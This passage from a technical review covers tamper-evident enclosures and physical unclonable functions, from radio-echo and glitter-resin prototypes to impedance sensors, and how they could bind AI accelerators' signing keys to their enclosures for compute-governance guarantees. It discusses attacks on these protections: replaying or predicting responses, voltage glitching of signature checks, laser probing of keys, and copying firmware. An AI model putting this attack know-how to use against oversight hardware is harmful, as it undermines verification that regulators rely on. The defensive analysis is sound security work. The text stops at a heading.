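- The robot held the needle still while the system took a reading. Ten sweeps of 250 milliseconds take 2.5 seconds, and a quick attacker might be finished by then.
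- The measuring equipment was outside the case. In a product it would have to be inside, in a well-covered region, or an attacker could tamper with it undetected.

Jamming the radio signal from outside should not help an attacker, since the jamming would set off the alarm. Staat and colleagues also suggest using much higher frequencies, up to the terahertz range, because shorter waves are affected by smaller objects. This would matter even more for a protected space the size of a chip package.

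The technique was in commercial use by 2022, despite the open questions. PHYSEC, a spin-off from the university in Bochum, was using it to protect components of critical infrastructure.

### Deriving a key from the echoes

Anti-tamper radio grew out of a more ambitious idea, deriving a secret key from an enclosure's radio response. Zenger, Holin and Steinschulte proposed this in *Enclosure-PUF*, a 2018 talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. Their homemade test device used aluminum foil to protect ordinary hardware from needles pushed through the case. It had no circuit for detecting attacks or deleting data because, as with the capacitive foil, an intrusion would itself spoil the key.

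Staat and colleagues note that the live demonstration showed the method's sensitivity but included no experimental results for repeatable attacks. Their own system only has to decide whether a response is close enough to the reference, which is much easier than producing the same key every time. It can ignore the least stable frequencies, and a designer can raise the threshold if there are too many alarms. A device that derives a key would have to measure in the same operating state each time, because the response jumps when the fans start.

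The key must also be unpredictable, and Staat and colleagues say that determining how much randomness the response contains is non-trivial. Counting the measured frequencies greatly overestimates it. If the echoes last only 15 nanoseconds, the response cannot change much over less than about 70 MHz, so 500 readings across 7 GHz contain only about 100 independent values. Some of these values will be similar in every server of the same model because the walls, boards and antenna positions are the same. An attacker with several servers of that model could estimate these shared features, so only the differences between individual servers make the key unpredictable.

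Comparing the echo pattern with a reference has no such requirement. But an outsider who receives only the message "no intrusion" has to trust the device that sent it, and that device may be in the suspect's possession.

### Inspecting a room without trusting its owner

Nuclear arms control is an extreme case of this problem. About 70 percent of the world's nuclear warheads are not deployed or are tactical weapons, and no treaty covers them. A country might let inspectors confirm that its stored warheads stay in place, but refuse to allow cameras or frequent visitors in the bunker. In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) applied the echo method to an entire storage room and named data centers as another possible use.

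Their test room was a steel shipping container, 6 meters long, with empty steel drums in place of warheads. A frame in the middle held two antennas and 20 small aluminum mirrors for radio waves. A motor can turn each mirror to any of 200 positions. A challenge is a list of 20 mirror positions, and the response is the signal strength at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 GHz. Setting the mirrors and measuring the response takes about 0.4 seconds.

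The inspection works as follows:

1. The inspector installs the mirrors and antennas, and the room is sealed.
2. The inspector measures the responses to a large number of random challenges and keeps the list secret.
3. From then on, the inspector works remotely and sends challenges to the host, who has to return each response within a short time.
4. If the response is close enough to the one on the list, the inspector accepts it and never uses that challenge again.

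The host could disturb the room between two queries, so the inspector sends them about a minute apart. Most can be decoys, with random mirror positions that are not on the list. The host cannot tell these from real queries, although the inspector has no way to check the answers to them. If one query in 60, chosen at random, is real, a host who disturbs the room for an hour has a 63 percent chance of being caught, and one who disturbs it for five hours has a more than 99 percent chance. A year of inspections would use up about 8,800 challenges, which the inspector could measure in an hour during the visit.

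Moving one drum about 1 millimeter changed the average response by more than three standard deviations beyond the usual variation over four weeks. Moving it about 7.5 millimeters had as much effect as removing it.

The host controls the building, the cables and the computers, so a normal alarm system would be worthless. Anti-tamper radio instead requires the host to respond correctly to a challenge that has never been used before. Tobisch and colleagues consider four ways the host could do this without keeping the room intact.

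Recording every response in advance would take about 15 billion years. A mirror has to turn by about 44 degrees before the change is reliably noticeable, so it has about eight distinguishable positions. Twenty mirrors therefore have 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations, and each takes 0.4 seconds to measure.

A copy of the room would have to match the original to within about a millimeter. The inspector can make copying harder by bringing irregular objects, such as balls of crumpled aluminum foil made shortly before the room is sealed.

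An accurate simulation of the container would have about a trillion unknowns. Tobisch and colleagues estimate that this is a thousand times the size of the largest such simulations run on supercomputers. The host would have only seconds to complete it.

The host can turn the mirrors at will, and so can collect examples and train a neural network to predict the responses. The team tried this with up to 1.28 million examples, and the predictions for 16 or more mirrors were not good enough to fool the inspector. But the errors shrank steadily as the number of examples grew. Extending the trend, the team estimated that a system with 16 mirrors could be broken with 3 million examples, which would take about two weeks to collect, and one with 20 mirrors with 11 million, which would take about eight weeks.

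Eight weeks is short compared with the years warheads spend in storage. The inspector cannot stop the host from collecting examples, because each reading takes less than a second and the apparatus is idle for most of every minute. Even the decoy queries give the host examples. Tobisch and colleagues therefore treat the number of mirrors as a setting to increase as needed, much like the length of a cryptographic key. Going from 16 to 20 mirrors almost quadrupled the number of examples needed. If that trend continued, 40 mirrors would require some 600 million examples and about eight years of measuring, but this is a long extrapolation from two numbers that are themselves estimates.

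### A programmable surface inside the case

Motorized mirrors are too bulky and slow for a server. In 2025 researchers combined anti-tamper radio with a reconfigurable intelligent surface, also called a metasurface, a flat panel of many small, electronically controlled reflectors. In the usual design, each reflector either reflects the wave unchanged or shifts it by half a cycle. Switching between the two changes whether the reflector's echo reinforces or cancels the others at the receiving antenna, without moving anything in the case.

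The researchers chose the surface's settings in two ways, one of which was at random. Random settings protect against an attacker who manipulates the radio signal so that the receiver measures a normal response during an intrusion. With only one reference response, the attacker always knows what to imitate. If the system keeps changing the surface, the correct response changes too, and the attacker would have to know the current setting.

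The other method is to look for settings of the surface that make intrusions easier to detect and the readings more robust. Suppose the echoes at one frequency add up to a strength of 1, and a needle adds 0.01. The distance *d* from the reference is 0.00005. If the surface makes most of the echoes cancel, so that their sum is 0.1, the same needle gives a distance of 0.0045, about 90 times as much. A fan blade that adds a small echo would also have a greater effect, so a useful setting must amplify the needle's effect more than that of normal disturbances. Noise in the receiver limits how weak the remaining signal can be.

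Staat, Paar and Kumar (2025), in *The Battle of Metasurfaces*, used panels with 256 reflectors. Such a panel has 2²⁵⁶ possible settings, too many to try them all, so they improved the settings step by step using feedback from radio measurements. The panels measured 36 by 25 cm and worked in the 5 GHz Wi-Fi band. One would cover about a quarter of the Dell server's lid.

### Predicting and replaying the response

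A large number of settings does not guarantee that the responses are hard to predict. Sol, Prod'homme and colleagues (2023), in *Experimentally realized physical-model-based wave control in metasurface-programmable complex media*, studied a closed metal cavity with four antennas and a surface of 68 two-state reflectors. The surface has about 3 × 10²⁰ settings, more than the estimated number of distinguishable challenges for the 20 mirrors. Yet measuring the responses to 398 random settings was enough to predict the responses to other settings. The variance of the responses across settings was about 380 times the variance of the prediction error. A neural network trained on 40,000 settings reached a ratio of only about 25.

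The difference came from using a compact physical model of how waves bounce between the antennas and the reflectors. Sol and colleagues fitted the model's parameters to the measurements without needing to know the shape of the cavity. Such a model may reduce the number of examples needed by much more than the constant factor that Tobisch and colleagues assumed for better neural networks. The model of Sol and colleagues assumes that each reflector stays in place and changes only how it scatters the wave, so it does not directly fit the nuclear inspection system, where a turning mirror moves metal through the room. It fits a programmable surface in a server much more closely.

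An attacker would still have to learn a few hundred settings and their responses. Somebody outside a sealed server has access to neither, as long as the surface, the receiver and the circuit that chooses the settings are all inside. An owner who can operate the system and read its output could collect them in minutes, and so could the host if a remote inspector used a programmable surface in place of the mirrors. The inspector could use the same kind of model to calculate the expected responses instead of measuring a long list, but that would not make them any harder for the host to predict.

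If the setting never changes, an attacker who controls the cable between the antenna and the receiver doesn't need to predict the response. They can replay a recording of an old one, and it will match perfectly. Random settings make the recording useless unless the same setting comes up again. An attacker might also imitate the echoes. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues, 2026) did this in open rooms, using a metasurface to reproduce recorded radio channels.

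An attacker can also use a reflecting panel, or metasurface, to counter the defender's. In an office, Staat, Paar and Kumar tested a metasurface that scrambles radio echoes to hide people's movements from an eavesdropper. When the eavesdropper added a second metasurface, the share of movements detected rose from 45 to 86 percent. A closed metal case makes both attacks much harder because the attacker first has to get a metasurface inside without triggering a system designed to detect a needle.

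## Light guides and electrical impedance as fingerprints

Visible light has a wavelength of less than a thousandth of a millimeter, so it is affected by much smaller objects than the radio waves in the server tests are. Several teams have therefore covered or filled a device with a transparent material and used the pattern of light inside that material as the fingerprint. Another approach needs no barrier and instead measures the wiring that supplies a circuit board with power, because the electrical behavior of that wiring changes when someone removes a part, attaches a probe or lifts off a heat sink.

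### A light guide over a circuit board

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center, developed an optical coating for military electronics that an enemy might capture. In *Secure Embedded Systems*, Vai, Whelihan and colleagues (2016) use a small surveillance drone as their example. They note that some military systems are left unattended for so long that it is difficult to keep a tamper sensor powered. Their design puts one or more light-emitting diodes (LEDs) and an image sensor on a finished circuit board, then covers the board with a thin sheet of transparent polymer.

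The sheet is a waveguide. Its core has a higher refractive index than the layers around it, so light that meets the boundary at a shallow angle reflects back into the core and travels across the board. Manufacturing leaves the boundaries slightly rough, and the roughness scatters the light differently on every board. The image sensor records the resulting pattern. A hole or scratch blocks some of the light and redirects some of the rest, so the pattern changes even if the damage happened while the board had no power.

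At power-up, a security coprocessor halts the main processor, reads the pattern from the image sensor and derives a key from it, using error correction to absorb small changes in the image. It then tries to decrypt the first start-up program with the key. It releases the main processor and then decrypts the operating system and the applications only if this succeeds. The manufacturer applies the coating last, so engineers can develop and test the software on uncoated boards.

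### Telling a probe mark from a warm day

Heat also changes the pattern. For *Robust Keys from Physical Unclonable Functions* (2014), Spain, Fuller and colleagues built five boards with three LEDs each and treated the image from each LED as a separate PUF, 13 of which were usable. They took 10,000 images of each while the temperature cycled between −10 and +50 °C over three hours. Then they pressed a tungsten probe into the coating of seven PUFs, withdrew it immediately and took another 10,000 images of each.

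Comparing the images directly worked poorly. A threshold strict enough to reject every damaged image would, on average, also have rejected about half of the intact ones. The team therefore searched for combinations of image features that react strongly to damage and weakly to heat. If *w* is a list of weights, one for each feature, the method looks for lists that give a high value of

*J*(*w*) = *w*ᵀ*Dw* / *w*ᵀ*Vw*.

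The numerator is the average squared distance between the damaged readings and the average intact reading, and the denominator is the ordinary variation among intact readings. If heat typically shifts one combination by 10 units and the probe shifts it by 12, the ratio is 1.44. If heat shifts another combination by 1 unit and the probe shifts it by 5, the ratio is 25, so the second combination is much more useful. The method keeps the 60 combinations with the highest ratios. With these, a threshold that rejected every damaged image accepted nearly all the intact ones.

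This success rate applies only to damage that was in the training data. Spain and colleagues trained the method on half of the images from every board, including images of every probe mark, and tested it on other images of the same boards. They acknowledge that a thorough test would need different PUFs. An attacker's mark on a new board could shift the pattern in a direction that the 60 combinations don't capture.

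The security of the key is also unknown. Only two of the PUFs shared a design, so the team could not measure how much the fingerprints of such boards differ. The 60 retained numbers are meant to leave enough entropy for a key, but the experiment gives no estimate of how many bits an attacker would have to guess.

### Edges, underside and vibration

Immler and colleagues, who built the capacitive cover, point out that the waveguide lies only on top of the board, so an attacker can approach from below or from the side without crossing it. They also criticize designs of this kind for ignoring uneven illumination and small movements of the coating relative to the image sensor, such as those caused by vibration. Either could change the image of an undamaged board.

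They also criticise an earlier description of the system for not mentioning tamper detection after start-up. Vai and colleagues do mention checks before, during and after start-up, but they do not describe how a running system would respond to a failed check.

Later designs address some of these problems. The patent *Phosphor-Loaded Waveguide* describes a waveguide with a luminescent material along the outer edges of its layers. Light that reaches an edge makes the material glow, so the edge becomes another light source and a probe has more light paths to avoid. The design still leaves the underside of the board open. *Optical physical unclonable function* (Vai, Gettings and Geis, 2017) lists physical stress, temperature, heat dissipation and aging as factors that affect the fingerprint. It also describes work on the waveguide's construction and longevity, and on cooling the board beneath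 it.

Esbach and colleagues applied an optical PUF to smartcards in 2012. Immler and colleagues compare it to the Philips coating, except that it uses light scattered back from the material instead of capacitance. They note that both leave the rest of a circuit board exposed and that neither addresses attacks on a running chip.

### A photograph of glitter

In *Glitter PUF*, Moeskops, Aljuffri and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology instead filled the whole space around a circuit board with transparent resin mixed with glitter. They first mounted a wide-angle camera and five LEDs on the board, and after pouring the resin they closed the box to block outside light. The glitter settles at random, and the fingerprint is a photograph of its reflections. The prototype used a 3D-printed case and a Raspberry Pi camera, an inexpensive hobbyist part.

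The design works without a battery and derives a key at start-up. The device averages 20 photographs, enhances their contrast and keeps the 20 percent of the image that changes least with temperature. It sorts the brightness values into intervals and uses stored offsets to correct small shifts, much as the capacitive foil does. With intervals 11 brightness levels wide, a value can move by up to five levels without causing an error. The device then divides the image into about 539,000 segments of three pixels each. It joins their values and computes a 256-bit key from them, so a single wrong segment gives a completely different key.

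Reading the fingerprint is slow because the glitter blocks much of the light. The best exposures lasted 40 to 55 seconds, or 20 to 24 seconds with all the LEDs on. Twenty exposures of 45 seconds take 15 minutes. Moeskops and colleagues call such exposures impractical for a product and suggest brighter LEDs or more transparent particles. The thesis behind the paper, also titled *Glitter PUF* (Moeskops, 2024), proposes imitation diamonds.

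To simulate aging, the team cycled the prototype 23 times between −10 and +60 °C. The image changed at first and then stabilized, so the team recommends enrolling a device only after about 20 such cycles. At least 95 percent of the segments stayed correct throughout, but with one of the settings a few failed on the undamaged device, which would have been enough to spoil the key.

The drilling test is harder to interpret. The team used drills from 0.1 to 3 millimeters in diameter and photographed the glitter after each one, starting with the smallest. After the 0.1-millimeter drill, only a small fraction of the segments were correct, and the team concluded that the PUF detects holes of this size. However, one sentence in the paper suggests that a photograph taken before drilling matched the reference about as poorly. If so, something other than the hole caused most of the errors, and the test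 does not show that the PUF can detect a hole this small. With intervals of five brightness levels, the share of correct segments began to fall sharply only at around 1 millimeter.

A 2-millimeter hole clearly changed one corner of the photograph but left the opposite side almost unaffected. The designers had hoped that every pixel would depend on all the glitter, so that the camera could detect holes outside its field of view. The prototype does not achieve this, so an attacker might look for places that the camera barely covers. The paper reports no comparison between separately made devices, so readers cannot judge from the key's length how hard it is to guess. A reading takes minutes, which is far too slow to stop an intruder who attacks the device while it is running.

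### The power network as a fingerprint

Every chip on a circuit board draws current through a shared network of voltage regulators, capacitors, copper layers and package wiring. The network's impedance is how much its voltage changes per ampere of change in current, and it depends on how fast the current varies. At low frequencies, the voltage regulator largely determines the impedance. At higher frequencies, the capacitors on the board matter more, and at the highest frequencies, the package and the chip dominate.

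A capacitor stops helping above a certain frequency because its metal parts have a small inductance *L*, which resists rapid changes in current. The frequency at which this happens is roughly

*f* = 1 / (2π√(*LC*)),

where *C* is the capacitance. With an inductance of 1 nanohenry, a 470-nanofarad capacitor reaches this point at about 7 MHz and a 47-nanofarad one at about 23 MHz. Measuring the impedance at many frequencies can therefore show what kind of part has changed as well as that something has.

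An inspector can take the measurement from outside with a network analyzer, an instrument that sends sine waves into the board and records how much comes back. The reflected share is

*S*₁₁ = (*Z* − *Z*₀) / (*Z* + *Z*₀),

where *Z* is the board's impedance and *Z*₀ that of the analyzer's cable, usually 50 ohms. A board with a purely resistive impedance of 0.05 ohms reflects 99.80 percent of the wave's amplitude, and one with 0.06 ohms reflects 99.76 percent, so the instrument has to detect very small differences. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) shows that adding capacitors to a board changes the reflection. *PDNPulse* (2022) also measures how a signal sent in at one point on the board arrives at others, and its experiments found that the method tolerates differences in where the probes touch the board. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) extends the reasoning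 from boards to the chips on them.

These methods allow a comparison but do not produce a key. Inspectors who bring their own analyzer do not have to trust the board's report about itself, but they must be able to reach and touch the board. Inspectors would also miss a probe that someone attached and removed between two visits, unless it left permanent damage.

### A network analyzer inside the chip

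Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik (2023), in *ImpedanceVerif*, moved the measurement into a chip on the board. They used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the customer can configure after manufacture, so the method needed no new hardware. One circuit wastes power in a regular rhythm, which makes the current rise and fall at a chosen frequency. A second circuit, a ring oscillator, runs more slowly when the supply voltage drops. The impedance is approximately

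|*Z*| ≈ *V* · (*f*off − *f*on) / (*f*off · Δ*I*),

where *V* is the supply voltage, *f*off and *f*on are the oscillator's speeds with the power-wasting circuit off and on, and Δ*I* is the extra current. For example, if an extra 0.1 amperes slows the oscillator by 0.5 percent on a 1-volt supply, the voltage has dropped by 5 millivolts and the impedance is 50 milliohms (mΩ). Taking each reading relative to the idle speed removes much of the effect of temperature on the oscillator.

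The team tested inexpensive development boards with AMD Spartan-7 chips. It measured each board 105 times at 152 frequencies between 100 Hz and 588 MHz. It then changed something and measured again. A full scan takes seconds.

| Change to the board | Frequency of the largest shift | Largest shift in average impedance |
|---|---|---|
| None, measured on different days | 316 MHz | 1.67 mΩ |
| Removing three 470 nF capacitors | 1.57 kHz | 3.83 mΩ |
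| Removing eight 47 nF capacitors | 39.9 MHz | 5.95 mΩ |
| Connecting an oscilloscope probe | 53 kHz | 6.05 mΩ |
| Holding an electromagnetic probe near the chip | 285 MHz | 13.65 mΩ |
| Polishing away part of the chip's package | 431 MHz | 18.49 mΩ |
| Adding a 10 mΩ resistor to the supply | 588 MHz | 52.08 mΩ |

The electromagnetic probe caused a shift about eight times as large as the ordinary variation without touching anything. Attackers use such probes to pick up a chip's signals without opening it, so a sensor that detects the probe can reveal an attack that leaves no hole. The shift was largest when the probe was directly above the part of the chip containing the sensor, and the authors suggest spreading several sensors across the chip.

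The result for the 470-nanofarad capacitors is less convincing. At 1.57 kHz, three of them together have an impedance of about 72 ohms, so removing them should hardly affect a network whose impedance is a small fraction of an ohm. This shift is also the closest to the ordinary variation, and drift between the two measurements may have caused it.

To set an alarm threshold, Mosavirik and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the readings in one set would have to shift to turn it into the other. A threshold of 3 separated all the changes they included in this analysis from the untouched boards. As in the radio test, the threshold came from the same data that it then classified. All the tests took place at room temperature, mostly with one board for each kind of tampering. The researchers propose enrolling reference readings at several temperatures and having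 the chip use its own thermometer to select the right ones.

The sensor works only while the chip has power. An attacker could switch the board off, remove a part, carry out the attack and solder the part back on. The authors argue that new solder would leave a different fingerprint, but they did not test this, and they accept that an attack could succeed if the remaining difference were below the threshold. A sensor on one power network can also miss changes to another. To detect three wires attached to an input-output port, they needed a separate sensor on that port's supply, which measured a shift of 22 mΩ.

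The method only compares measurements with a reference stored on the chip. The paper reports small differences between untouched boards and suggests that these might one day supply a key, but it covers too few boards to tell.

Wires that carry data need their own sensor. The patent *Bus Authentication and Anti-Probing Architecture* proposes that a processor and its memory authenticate the lines between them using small variations in impedance along each line. Attaching a probe to a line would change these variations.

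### Detecting a missing heat sink

Removing the heat sink from a processor mounted face-down exposes the back of the chip, which the Philips coating left unprotected. An attacker can then use a laser to read or disturb the transistors through the silicon. The removal is hard to detect because the heat sink usually has no electrical connection to the chip. In *BackMon*, Mosavirik and Tajik (2024) tested whether they could detect it through the power network.

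Researchers exposed an AMD Zynq UltraScale+ chip on a commercial board in four steps: switching off the fan, then removing the fan, the finned heat sink and the metal heat spreader in turn. After each step, they measured the impedance 110 times from 100 Hz to 1 GHz. They repeated the experiment at −5, +5, +25 and +45 °C. At +25 °C, two sets of readings from the untouched device differed by at most 2.12 mΩ. Every step of the attack caused a clearly larger shift between 100 kHz and 10 MHz at all four temperatures, although removing the heat spreader had less effect at +45 °C than at −5 °C.

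Mosavirik and Tajik attribute the shift mainly to heat. Without its cooling, the chip gets warmer, which changes the electrical properties of the board and package. This explanation suggests two weaknesses that the experiments leave open. An attacker who cools the bare chip some other way may be able to hide much of the signal. A failed fan also looks like the first step of an attack, since switching off the fan was enough to trigger detection. If the system responded by erasing its keys, a routine hardware fault would cause a permanent loss.

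Legitimate maintenance is also a problem. The authors argue that an attacker could not put the heat sink back exactly as it was, because the glue would spread differently. If they are right, a technician could not do so either, and the device would need a new reference after every such repair. Like the earlier method, this one only allows a comparison with the reference and does not produce a key.

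### One die checking its neighbors

*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) describes the impedance experiment closest to an accelerator package. The experiment used a large AMD FPGA that combines three programmable dies with high-bandwidth memory in one package. The dies share a power network and sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon that contains the wiring between them. One die, the verifier, contains 32 blocks, each with a circuit that wastes power at a chosen frequency and a sensor that measures tiny changes in signal speed. The other dies can be idle, and they need no sensor and no data connection to the verifier.

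The team compared sets of 500 or 1,000 readings with a *t*-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its statistical uncertainty. A value beyond ±4.5 counted as a change. The verifier distinguished:

- an encryption circuit on the neighboring die from the same circuit with a hidden addition that leaks its key;
- a design that used 129 of the interposer's lines from one that used 133;
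- two versions of the same circuit on the farthest die that differed only in their internal wiring.

Repeated readings of an unchanged design stayed within the limit in each case.

All of this tampering was simulated by reprogramming the FPGA. Nobody cut into the package, attached a probe to the interposer or replaced a die or memory stack. Using four more lines also changes the circuits at both ends of those lines, so the second result does not show that the verifier would detect a needle touching one of them. The paper reports no tests at different temperatures.

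Drift matters because the *t*-test becomes more sensitive as the number of readings grows. If aging moved the average by only a tenth of the spread between single readings, the *t*-value would exceed 4.5 with about 4,000 readings in each set. The difference would be real, but the test could not show whether an attacker had caused it.

Monfared and colleagues also want to let a remote user check the package. As in the remote inspection of the storage room, the user would have a list of challenges and responses from enrollment and use each challenge only once. Each challenge is a random combination of power-wasting circuits, sensors and frequencies. A dishonest owner could not replay an old answer but might be able to calculate a new one. In a linear electrical network, the effect of several currents is the sum of their separate effects. With 32 power-wasting circuits and 32 sensors, an owner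 who could operate the verifier would then need to measure only 1,024 pairs at each frequency to predict the answers for every combination. Monfared and colleagues do not test this attack.

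## Tying an AI chip's keys to its enclosure

A remote user who checks an accelerator package by its impedance needs a list of challenges and responses for that package. A key derived from an enclosure would simplify the check, because a valid signature made with it would show that the enclosure was intact when the chip last started. Two papers suggest this for AI chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) was written for ARIA, a British government research funder. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) collects ideas from a 2024 workshop, and its co-authors include Vincent Immler, lead author of the papers on the capacitive foil. Both papers cover enclosure PUFs in a few paragraphs, as one option among several, and neither gives a design or measurements.

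### From the enclosure to a signed statement

Petrie and Aarne want AI developers and governments to be able to prove claims about how they use their chips without revealing their models or data. A company might prove, for instance, that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation. In their proposal, a small "guarantee processor" observes the AI chip's workload, checks it against the agreed rule and signs a certificate. An enclosure surrounds both processors. Without it, the owner could feed the guarantee processor false data or copy its signing key.

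Taken together, the two papers imply the following steps:

1. When the chip starts, a circuit inside measures the enclosure and derives a key from it.
2. This enclosure key decrypts the chip's private signing key, which the chip stores only in encrypted form. It may also decrypt the firmware, the basic software that the chip needs to run.
3. The measuring circuit switches to continuous monitoring. If it detects an intrusion, it deletes the enclosure key and everything that the key has decrypted.
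4. The guarantee processor signs statements about the workload, and an outsider checks them with the matching public key. This kind of signed proof is called attestation.

If somebody drills through the enclosure while the chip is off, the first step gives a wrong key and the second step fails. The chip may still compute, but it can no longer prove what it is running.

Tying the keys to the enclosure protects only against attacks that damage the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne also list attacks that leave it intact, such as exploiting a firmware bug or disguising a forbidden workload as a permitted one. The chip would still have its key after such an attack and would sign false certificates.

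### Evidence that someone opened a chip

Some agreements only require that cheating be discovered afterwards. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for these agreements, as long as nobody can open many chips undetected.

If opening the enclosure destroys a chip's signing key, a verifier can check for tampering over a network by asking every chip for a signature, whereas someone has to inspect a seal in person. Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips and secretly opens 100 of them. Inspectors who examine the seals on 300 randomly chosen chips have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one broken seal. If the owner opens only five chips, the chance falls to 14 percent. A signature check could cover all 10,000 chips every day.

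A missing signature does not prove tampering, since chips also fail for ordinary reasons. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. An owner could hide a few opened chips among the broken ones or report them as lost. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any that stop.

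A valid signature proves only that the signer has the key, and an owner who has copied the key can load it onto another machine. O'Gara and colleagues describe this attack on location checks, in which a chip proves roughly where it is by how quickly it answers a nearby server. A second machine with the copied key could answer from the permitted location while the real chip ran elsewhere. Signed evidence is therefore reliable only if nobody has extracted the key.

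### Stopping the chip's later use

An owner who openly breaks an agreement may not care about certificates. An opened chip loses its key, but its arithmetic circuits still work, so the owner can keep using them unless the chip needs something that the key unlocks.

O'Gara and colleagues note that deleting information is easier than destroying a chip's ability to function. Some of their suggestions therefore make the chip depend on information it can delete. One is to store calibration constants that the chip's input and output circuits need to work properly. Another is to build part of the chip from reprogrammable logic, as in an FPGA, which does nothing until it receives its configuration. They propose deleting the constants or configuration after an intrusion. With an enclosure PUF, the chip could also keep this data encrypted under the enclosure key, so it would be unreadable after an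 attack on a switched-off chip.

A chip that loses its private key can also lose its connection to other chips. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange data. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor encrypt its outgoing data and send the decryption key only to approved chips, encrypted with their public keys. A chip without its private key could not read this data and would drop out of the cluster. But if an owner bypassed the guarantee processors on many chips, those chips could exchange data with one another unencrypted. Commercial hardware already encrypts links between chips. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among the 72 AI processors in a rack.

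The surest way to stop later use is to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe antifuses, memory cells that a high voltage permanently connects. A chip could contain thousands or millions of them and work only if they had the right pattern, which the tamper response would ruin. Dalrymple's talk *flexHEG* (2025) combines this idea with PUFs. The antifuses would lie between PUF layers, and keys from those layers would decrypt the chip's memory. Cutting into the chip would make it useless. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a BSides Las Vegas talk on work supported by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also argues that physical destruction gives stronger guarantees than erasing keys.

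Destroying a chip during an attack would require a battery, which an enclosure PUF is meant to avoid. Both 2025 papers suggest using one to keep the sensors working when outside power is off. A chip without a battery could blow its fuses at the next start, after failing to derive its key, but an attacker already inside the enclosure could first disable the circuit that blows them.

False alarms would also do more damage. A device that derives a wrong key because of noise can measure again, but a chip with blown fuses cannot be recovered. If each chip gave a false alarm once a century, a cluster of 16,000 would lose about 160 chips a year.

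### How quickly the enclosure can respond

Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving a key may take seconds, which is too long to stop some attacks on a running chip. Among the prototypes, the capacitive cover takes 384 milliseconds to measure its nodes for the key, while the glitter-filled resin needs about 15 minutes of photographs. The delay does not matter if the chip is off, because there is no decrypted key to steal.

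For a running chip, both papers propose pairing key derivation with live sensing. The capacitive cover already does this, and a single scan of its differential nodes takes 38 milliseconds. Its circuit board lies about 7 millimeters below the surface, so a drill advancing at 1 millimeter per second would take about seven seconds to reach it, enough time for many scans. A punch moving at 1 meter per second would take only about seven milliseconds, so the cover would have to rely on its faster check for broken electrodes. An enclosure closer to the chip would leave even less time.

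Live sensing is therefore a reasonable answer to this objection for capacitive enclosures. An optical enclosure that takes minutes to read would need a separate sensor.

### Firmware that leaks once

Even if each chip has its own enclosure key, the firmware that the key unlocks is normally the same on every chip of that model. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained the firmware once could therefore unlock all their chips, and that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. An attacker might also copy the decrypted firmware from one running chip.

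A leaked copy alone might not be enough. Many chips run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and a chip could also refuse firmware that is not encrypted with its own key. The attacker would then have to make the chip skip these checks. Petrie and Aarne describe a common way to defeat a signature check, which is to disturb the supply voltage at the exact moment the chip performs it. Chips can include protections against this, but an owner who has removed the enclosure can try repeatedly.

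The objection is weaker if the enclosure key unlocks something that differs from chip to chip:

| Unlocked by the enclosure key | Different on each chip? | What an opened chip loses | What one leak allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Yes | Attestation | Signing in the name of that chip |
| Key for encrypted links | Yes | Contact with approved chips | Posing as that chip and reading data sent to it |
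| Firmware | Usually not | The ability to start | Starting other opened chips, if they accept the copy |
| Configuration of reprogrammable logic | Only if the manufacturer varies it | The functions built from that logic | Restoring them on chips with the same configuration |
| Calibration constants | If the manufacturer tunes each chip | Normal operation | Tuning other opened chips, if the procedure leaks |

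Individual calibration constants look like the best of these options for stopping later use, but Petrie and Aarne raise the same objection to them. The owner could obtain the manufacturer's tuning procedure and work out new constants for each opened chip. The cost would depend on how long tuning takes and what equipment it requires, neither of which is estimated in either paper.

Another answer is to rely less on firmware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that sophisticated physical attacks could defeat a firmware-based off-switch at a single point of failure, and proposes building off-switches directly into the chip. A leaked file would not remove these off-switches. But manufacturers could not add such circuits to existing chips, and Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding hardware changes to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years.

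### A key that the chip has to use

At start-up, the enclosure key must pass along wires and through registers, the small memory cells in a processor. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could read it there with a microprobe or by laser voltage probing. In laser voltage probing, the attacker shines a laser at a transistor through the back of the silicon, and the reflected light varies with the transistor's voltage.

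A "strong PUF", one with enough randomness to supply many different keys, would let the chip avoid reading the same secret repeatedly. Petrie and Aarne explain that this solves only part of the problem, because the chip has to derive a key again to decrypt anything encrypted with it. The chip could re-encrypt its secrets with a new key at every start, but an attacker who captured one of these keys and the data encrypted with it would still get the signing key.

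Petrie and Aarne also suggest arranging the enclosure so that an attacker must destroy the PUF before reaching the sensitive wires. This is better than limiting how often the key appears, because it prevents the attack. But it works only if reaching the wires destroys enough of the fingerprint, and the smaller repaired hole in the capacitive cover destroyed far too little. The enclosure would also have to protect the back of the chip, where the laser enters and the cooling plate sits.

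A chip can reduce the number of wires that need this protection. O'Gara and colleagues recommend a small, separate cryptographic module that keeps its keys away from the main processor. The module could sign a certificate without passing on the signing key, but it would have to pass on any firmware or model weights it decrypted, so they would be exposed elsewhere in the package.

Even one stolen key can affect other chips, because each chip in the proposed cluster uses the same encryption key for every chip it sends data to. An attacker who compromised one recipient could therefore read the sender's traffic or forge messages from it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the sender occasionally sign with its private key to limit forgery.

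### When the owner is the attacker

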